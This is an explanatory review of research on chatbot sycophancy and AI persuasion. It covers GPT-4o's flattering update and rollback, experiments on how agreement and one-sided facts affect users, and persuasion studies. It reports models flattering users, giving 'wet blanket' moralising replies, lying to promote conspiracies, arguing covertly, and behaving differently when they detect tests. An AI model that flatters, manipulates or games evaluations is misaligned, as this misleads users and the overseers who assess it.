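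Users approved of the model in the test but complained loudly within days. One possible reason is that flattery is pleasant at first but becomes irritating with repetition. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Romero offers another explanation, that most users accept flattery and the complaints came from an influential minority who want to be challenged. Ratings from the days after launch could help distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI has not published them.

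### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

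Training is harder to change than a system prompt. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users just after the rollback that system prompts are too blunt to teach a model to disagree gracefully. OpenAI was relying more on training for that. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a trustworthy AI research group at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

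As one remedy, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if people tire of constant praise. But in the earlier worked example, flattery succeeded over a longer horizon because it changed the users. A long-term measure therefore protects people only if their standards don't change, or if the company also judges replies by something other than satisfaction.

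OpenAI also promised users more choice of personality, saying one default couldn't suit 500 million people. This lets people ask for a blunter assistant, but it also lets those who like constant agreement ask for more of it.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users objected. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, reports that they complained of losing their rapport with the old model and said the new one couldn't follow the private language they had built up. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users. In October he announced a new version of ChatGPT that could have more of the qualities people had liked in GPT-4o, for users who wanted them.

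OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying users had wanted more time to move creative work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that share is of all ChatGPT users, it could still be several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them started building their own versions before the deadline. By then, GPT-4o was also the subject of lawsuits over users' deaths.

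These users missed a version that OpenAI considered more balanced than the April update, which it had withdrawn months earlier, and warmth isn't the same as sycophancy. Months of use may have changed what they wanted from an assistant, which would fit the theory. But people who had always liked a warm, chatty style would have complained in the same way, and nobody had recorded these users' preferences before they started using the assistant.

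Either way, the protests affected later models. A few months after OpenAI withdrew the April update for being too flattering, it adjusted its assistant for users who found the replacement model too cold.

### What current models do

GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor by OpenAI's own measure, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The October 2026 article is based on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Outside researchers have found improvements on related risks. The nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o.

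System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, treat the subject unevenly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18, and includes mental-health tests with simulated users. Its chapters on safety, health and alignment have no separate section on sycophancy, although OpenAI promised in 2025 to test for it before launches. OpenAI may well still run such tests without giving them their own section.

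Anthropic has been more explicit. Its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 already covered sycophancy, and its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 described the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. The card also reported a slight increase in what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

That side effect points to a wider difficulty. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how readily models give way to a user with how readily they revise an answer when other information in the conversation warrants it. Models that deferred less to users also tended to revise less when they should. The researchers found the same link when they tried to reduce sycophancy with special instructions or by adjusting the models' internal activity. If the job-seeker from the earlier example mentions that their partner has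 found work in the new city, a good assistant should change its advice. A model that has merely become stubborn would not, yet it would score well on many sycophancy tests.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on its behaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a similar finding from OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). A model that behaves more candidly when it detects a test could look less sycophantic in evaluations than it is with ordinary users.

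### Would anyone notice a milder version?

People reacted quickly to the April 2025 update, which suggests that an assistant could not grossly flatter hundreds of millions of people without anyone noticing. Milder flattery might go unnoticed. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with long-term risks from AI, wrote at the time that people were complaining because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected more skilful models to avoid detection. Romero similarly suggested that most people enjoy flattery as long as it seems honest.

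GPT-4o's history gives this some support. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 implies that the version of GPT-4o in use by August 2025, which was no longer the one that had caused the uproar, was still more than three times as sycophantic as GPT-5 by the company's measure. OpenAI had kept a noticeably agreeable assistant in service for months after the rollback, and its most devoted users asked for it back. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examined Reddit discussions of ChatGPT, found some users who no longer trusted its feedback because it would validate any position. Others defended its affirming style, including one who wrote as a mental-health professional.

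Users still disagree about whether the flattery has gone or has only become harder to see. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, published in September 2026, describes a few informal tests by a journalist ("glazing" is slang for heavy flattery). When the journalist said that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT began by agreeing with part of the claim. When the journalist said in a fresh conversation that social media had made people lonelier, it began "Broadly, yes". Both replies added many qualifications, and a single pair of answers proves little, since the second claim might have better evidence behind it. But the journalist could see the shift only by arguing both sides in separate conversations. Someone who asks once, with a sincere opinion, gets one reasonable-sounding reply and has nothing to compare it with.

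## Experiments in which the assistant agrees with the user

Researchers can measure the effect of an assistant's agreement by randomly assigning people to a more or less agreeable assistant and then asking everyone the same questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often assistants side with users, then ran three experiments on how this affects people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026).

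### How often assistants side with the user

The researchers gave 11,587 personal questions and statements to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They kept the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do, and calculated the share that approved.

About 3,000 of the prompts were ordinary requests for advice that professional columnists or Reddit users had also answered. The columnists and Reddit users approved 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. Another 6,560 prompts mentioned something potentially harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models approved 47% of the time.

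The remaining 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask readers who was at fault. The researchers picked only posts where readers had blamed the author, and the models took the author's side in 51% of them. The Decoder quotes a post by someone who left rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

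Cheng and colleagues summarize this as models affirming users 49% more often than people did. The figure looks like the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is probably a gap in percentage points, not a proportional increase.

The Reddit result is weaker than it sounds, because every post came with a guilty verdict and so any disagreement with Reddit counts as siding with the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title that they asked the models for only a verdict on these posts, so random verdicts would also have cleared about half the posters. The ordinary advice questions are better evidence that models lean towards the user, since people approved of a fair share of those too. But for a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies were clearly enough for or against the user to count. The researchers report the same pattern when they counted the unclear replies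 in different ways.

It's also debatable which people a model should resemble. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply in *Science* to a letter on this point, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect. Cheng and colleagues, who wrote the reply, had compared models with strangers who had no stake in the user's quarrel. Close friends might side with the user more or less often than strangers do.

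### What approval does to people in a quarrel

In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit readers had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken their side. Participants read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict, and wrote a message to the other person in the story. They then rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7, and how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

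In the live-chat experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Participants then answered the same rating questions.

All three experiments were preregistered, and they had 2,405 participants in total. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on the seven-point scales, with the percentage change in brackets.

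| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they knew far more about them than a reply could cover. In the live chat, the standardised effects were roughly 0.6 on feeling in the right and 0.25 on willingness to repair the relationship, as calculated from the published confidence intervals. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants whose assistant had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose assistant had approved.

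Warm wording didn't change these judgements. Participants trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but it swayed them no more than the same text labelled as AI. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and Stanford University (2026) reports that participants rated the approving and disapproving assistants as equally objective. The ratings may have been equal because the approving replies rarely told users outright that they were right. For example, when a user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model's reply attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

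People also preferred the assistant that approved of them. They rated its replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality, reported 6 to 9% more trust in it in the wording experiment and the live chat, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Training on approval can pick up this kind of preference.

### Agreement compared with what?

These experiments compared approval with outright disapproval. If people would have rated their own behaviour at 5 without any advice, a one-point gap between the groups could mean that the agreeable assistant raised the rating to 6 or that the critical one lowered it to 4. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

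In one test in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people had a single conversation with either an agreeable assistant or a neutral one. The neutral assistant's replies were normal GPT-4o answers with any validating language removed in a second pass. People who discussed a conflict with the agreeable assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than people who discussed one with the neutral assistant.

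Blaming the other person isn't quite the same as believing you are in the right, but the result suggests that a good part of the gap in the *Science* experiments arose because the critical assistant persuaded people that they had behaved badly. If so, an agreeable assistant might leave a user no more stubborn than before, but without the criticism that would have led to an apology.

### Praise and one-sided facts

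Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on politics with 3,285 people. Participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with an assistant instructed either to validate their views or to challenge them. Brief conversations with the validating assistant made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the challenging one had the opposite effect. People who had used the validating assistant also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the validating assistant as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased.

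Some participants talked to a model without special instructions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that these standard models had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments therefore show the effect a deliberately sycophantic assistant can have, which may be larger than that of an ordinary one.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments, the last of which separated facts from validation. Some assistants supplied facts about the topic, while others only agreed or disagreed with the user. One-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A user who asks for a drier tone because flattery irritates them may therefore be removing the part that least affects their opinions.

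Selected facts can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly, as Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Suppose a user is trying to discover the rule behind some sequences of three numbers, and thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" equally likely. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that 100 sequences fit the broader rule and 10 of those also fit the narrower one. The user guesses the narrower rule, and the assistant obligingly offers 8-10-12. That sequence has a 1 in 10 chance under the narrower rule and 1 in 100 under the broader one, so by Bayes' rule the user's confidence in the guess should rise from 50% to

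$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 91\%$$

But the assistant chose the example to fit the user's guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true, so the user became much surer without learning anything about which rule was correct. If the broader rule were true, an assistant that picked sequences from it at random would contradict the guess nine times out of ten.

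Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of this game with GPT-5.1, where the true rule was "any even numbers". When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of players had found the rule by the third round. With the model's default behaviour, only 5.9% had, though their confidence rose about as much as that of players whose assistant was told to pick confirming examples. Players whose assistant was told to be enthusiastic and validating did no worse than those with the default, and 11.8% of them found the rule. As in the political experiments, the choice of evidence seems to have done more harm than the praise.

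### When agreement does not strengthen a view

In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, researchers instructed GPT-4 to strengthen participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration, to weaken them, or to talk about something other than politics. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the model could strengthen it.

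*AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, by Sevi and Mekik, seems to describe the same experiment more cautiously. It puts the drop at about 4 percentage points and says that GPT-4 reduced confidence "more reliably" than it raised it. It reports that 1,293 people took part in both waves, so if the experiment is the same, about a third of the participants had dropped out before the follow-up. The asymmetry does not hold everywhere, since Smithsonian Magazine reports an election experiment in which a bot on the voter's own side strengthened preferences.

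In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues looked for an effect of sycophancy in spoken conversation. They asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own opinions. When the model was told to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved 0.96 points in that direction compared with the control group. When it had to argue the opposite, they moved 0.38 points towards "too far". With no assigned position, it still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which an assistant that merely echoed each user would not be expected to do.

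A second AI model read the transcripts and found sycophancy in 98% of the conversations without an assigned position and about 87% of the rest. Sycophancy had no detectable link with how opinions changed, although people felt that a sycophantic model agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and thought it more persuasive. However, only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, too few for a precise comparison. The estimate is compatible with an effect of up to half a point in either direction, which is larger than the shift that GPT-4o produced without an assigned position. The researchers also didn't assign sycophancy at random, so some other feature of the conversations could have masked an effect.

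Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions instead of opinions. Each of their 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with another person or choosing investments. People first stated which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to an assistant. The assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, the conversations brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% had expected the assistant to drive these participants apart.

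The most likely explanation for the assistant's moderating effect is that even a biased adviser mentions things people haven't thought of. On tasks with a right answer, the assistant made participants slightly more accurate. A more sycophantic version, which was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument, had a weaker moderating effect but still didn't push people further apart than deciding alone. The ordinary assistant was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, whose sycophancy had shown no clear trend over time.

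Participants rated the extra-sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues, who had 500 people try three assistants and found that 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, more than chose the neutral or the challenging one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people like agreement up to a point and that current assistants are already near it, which would explain both results. Training on immediate approval would then stop rewarding more flattery at some level, unless people's tastes changed along the way.

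### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. Approval made a large difference compared with condemnation, but little or no difference to blame compared with a neutral reply. Conlon and Schwardmann compared talking to an assistant with having no conversation, and found that the assistant made people's choices more moderate.

The subject probably matters too. In a personal quarrel, the assistant gets only the user's account, and its reply can be most of the advice the user gets, since they may not have asked anyone else. Cheng and colleagues also chose ambiguous disputes for the live chat, to leave room for people to change their minds. On immigration, most people have heard their own side's arguments for years, so repeating them adds little, whereas a good objection might be new to them.

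Agreeing with people about a quarrel also flatters their self-image more than agreeing with them about healthcare policy, because it implies that they behaved decently. Yet Rathje and colleagues found a boost to self-image after political conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear boost after three weeks of conversations about personal problems, compared with the neutral assistant. The boost may fade, or people may notice flattery less once they are used to it.

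A ceiling effect could produce the same asymmetry without any psychological cause. The confidence of someone who starts at 90% can rise by only 10 points but fall by 90. If most of Sevi and Mekik's participants started near the top, GPT-4 had little room to strengthen their views. Analysing separately the participants who started out unsure would show whether this was the reason. A ceiling effect can't explain all the findings, because Rathje and colleagues did raise certainty on highly polarised topics, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence of ceiling effects in their data.

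### A changed value or an excuse?

Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they had behaved well in one dispute and whether they would make amends, but not how much they cared about honesty or loyalty in general. Someone might refuse to apologise because they now care less about others, or because they have become convinced that they did nothing wrong this time.

The reply about the girlfriend offers an excuse of this kind. It describes the lie as an attempt to understand the relationship and does not imply that lying to a partner is fine. The user can therefore go on valuing honesty without feeling that they have fallen short of it.

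An agreeable assistant could still temporarily shift a user's value priorities in a single judgement, even if the lasting order of their values doesn't change. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the agreeable replies mentioned the other person, and that person's perspective, less often than the critical ones did. If an assistant tells the job-seeker from the earlier example how brave the move is and doesn't mention the partner, the job-seeker may decide without weighing closeness against career.

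An experiment could test whether the assistant changed participants' values or only gave them an excuse by also asking them to judge a stranger who had done the same thing. Participants whose values had changed should be more lenient towards the stranger too, while those who had only been given an excuse should excuse themselves and still blame the stranger. The live-chat experiment included neither this question nor a values questionnaire, so its results fit both possibilities, though an excuse is the simpler explanation for a change after eight rounds of chat.

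An excuse can itself do harm, because the other person still gets no apology. People who keep excusing the same lapse may also eventually change the value to match their behavior, but this is a conjecture, and testing it would require repeated measurements over months.

### Beyond one conversation

An experiment that ends with the conversation can't show whether the effect persists after a night's sleep or a talk with the other person, or whether people who said they wouldn't apologise kept to that.

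Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where easy approval could do harm. People with the agreeable assistant felt increasingly understood by it, though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than it was for the neutral assistant's users (d = 0.19). The agreeable assistant's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

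Participants did not spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble. The shift towards asking the assistant for advice appeared early and then persisted. These are small changes in where people look for understanding, and the study did not measure their values.

Three weeks is also short compared with the years over which values normally change, and the participants were paid to talk on a schedule. Outside a study, people who enjoy being agreed with can return as often as they like to an assistant that may remember what they said last time.

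## Experiments in which the assistant tries to persuade, in one sitting and over eight weeks

In directed persuasion, researchers instruct an assistant to move people towards a particular position. In most of these experiments, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100, talk to the assistant for about ten minutes, and rate the statement again. A control group talks about something else or has no conversation, and the difference between the groups' final ratings is the persuasive effect.

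These experiments measure how persuasive an assistant can be when it is told to persuade and the participant has agreed to talk. Ordinary use often meets neither condition, so researchers disagree about how far the results apply to daily life.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, over about nine minutes. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points.

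Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in pre-training computing power adding about 1.6 points. Later training made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably about the same size.

The researchers also trained a reward model, similar to the preference models described earlier, to predict how far a reply will change someone's mind rather than how much people will like it. At each turn, they used it to choose from at least 12 drafts the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the two open models' initial effect of 7.3 points. It made the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with modest computing resources could do the same, without a large provider's safeguards.

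Giving the model information about the participant, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points. This counts against the idea that assistants would be persuasive mainly because they have so much information about their users. But the model could respond to what participants typed even without this information, so the experiment tested the value of extra personal data and didn't measure the effect of responding to the individual.

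The instructions given to the model mattered more. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which campaigners use to get people talking about their own experiences, both did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

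When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Across all models, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who started out opposed, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

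The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes similar experiments that Lin and colleagues ran with voters before three national elections and reported in *Nature* in 2025. Two months before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because they had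 already heard so much about both candidates.

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles changed how they said they would vote. About a third of the American effect remained a month later. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of both the *Nature* and the *Science* papers, pointed out that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

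Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. One issue was whether immigrants in the US illegally should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a model raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, models moved people 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video screen blank, so the researchers estimated the advertisement's effect by adjusting a figure from an earlier experiment.

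These effects look much larger than those in the US election partly because they are based on the number of people who cross from one side to the other. A small change of mind can move someone from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree", which counts as a full conversion.

People also spent more time with the models than with the advertisement. A typical conversation had seven turns and included 614 words from the model, which would take two or three minutes just to read. The advertisement may therefore have been at least as persuasive per minute, and the advantage of a chatbot is that some people will spend the extra time with it.

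Chen and colleagues could not fully reproduce the benefit of concentrating on facts. The instruction that had worked best in the British experiments made no clear difference overall, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A model's effect evidently depends on how well it handles a large number of facts as well as on how many it uses.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models and expert humans tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research,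 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

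The AI's lead came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did as well as the coached debaters. Text therefore suits AI better than the face-to-face conversations canvassers usually have, where a model can't show someone six paragraphs at once.

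In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Linch, a writer for the research organisation Forethought, reviews this literature in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (2026) and objects that we may learn little about real donations from decisions about a few pence.

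Changes in opinion may also be a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it also showed that a model's effects on attitudes and actions can be unrelated, and that factual conversations were less effective at getting people to act.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The effect of one conversation thus seems to fall by more than half within a month and to lose most of the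 rest within a year, though a small part can last.

### Why AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories

In the best-known early experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted at least two months. This was surprising because many psychologists thought people held such beliefs for emotional or social reasons and so wouldn't be swayed by evidence.

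The same researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), have since tested why it worked. In *Just the Facts*, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. Belief fell about as much when they told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. Halving the length of the AI's replies made no clear difference. Only removing the facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect.

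The first experiment had enough people to detect a halving of the effect, but smaller reductions could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result fits the political experiments. People seem to have changed their minds mainly because the AI gave them relevant reasons, not because it was friendly or seemed neutral.

The reasons an assistant gives can also mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after a model had argued for the conspiracy. Models told to use only accurate information were much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Participants whose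 belief had increased changed their minds back after a correction.

### Does the back-and-forth matter?

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that a conversation persuades more than a single message. A conversation should persuade more if dialogue influences people more deeply than a feed because an assistant can answer objections. In two experiments with 3,681 people in total, GPT-4 argued about immigration or about whether teachers should share their political views. Some people read a general message and others read one written for someone like them. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or asked questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons for changing their minds. All four methods moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly more persuasive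 than the others.

In the *Science* experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues had enough participants to detect differences of 2 points or more. A gain of 41 to 52% over 2.5 to 4 points is only about 1 to 2 points, which their experiments could easily have missed. The two studies also used different models and message lengths.

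In the conspiracy experiments, a single message also worked, but the AI had written it to address the reasons each participant had just given. Someone who asks an assistant about a job offer has likewise described their situation before the first reply, so that reply may do much of the persuading.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, researchers told people what to discuss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave people a chatbot for eight weeks and let them choose what to talk about. The researchers preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. Another had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified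 chatbot and then a single openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about 10.6 times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

The smaller effect is close to the limit of what an experiment of this size can measure. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.085. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would narrow that margin. Even without the adjustment, the top of the range is about 0.12, only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

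The comparison probably favors the open conversation somewhat, because it came at the end and people had less time to forget it. The effect of such conversations fades quickly. If 15% of the effect remained a year later, as in the study of expert persuaders, it would be about 0.05.

The small effect could have two explanations, depending on how many people mentioned the policy. Perhaps most of them did at some point, and the covert arguments were about a tenth as persuasive as the open conversation. Or perhaps very few did, and the covert arguments were just as persuasive as the open conversation. In that case, they would have to reach only 9% of the group to produce an average of 0.034 if the effect never wore off, or about 24% if 60% of it faded before the final survey.

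Velez and colleagues stress that a chatbot can't make users sit through an open attempt at persuasion, and they conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. For elections, that conclusion holds whether the covert arguments were rare or weak, because people normally talk to chatbots about policy only rarely.

For personal decisions, it matters a great deal why the covert arguments had little effect. Few people often ask an assistant about economic policy, but the job-seeker may return every night to the same question about career and partner. This person is fairly safe if covert arguments are weak, but if they had little effect because the subject seldom came up, we can infer much less from the experiment about someone who keeps returning to one subject. A similar experiment on a subject that participants already discuss often would help settle this.

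### The gap between the laboratory and the world

The economist Karthik Tadepalli calls the usual experiment "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for effects outside experiments and finds almost none. In the 2026 US midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it for Republicans, and Republicans did badly. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas Tadepalli would expect them to have underestimated Republicans if the advertising had produced a late swing. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models described five, none of which gained a real audience.

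This evidence counts more strongly against a huge effect than a small one. Many things decide an election, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. The advertisements were also mostly videos, not conversations. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one in which Democratic politicians ride inside a Trojan horse labelled "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". A strategist told NHPR that such advertisements may have failed because they were absurd. If so, their failure is weak evidence about whether a well-informed chatbot can change someone's mind.

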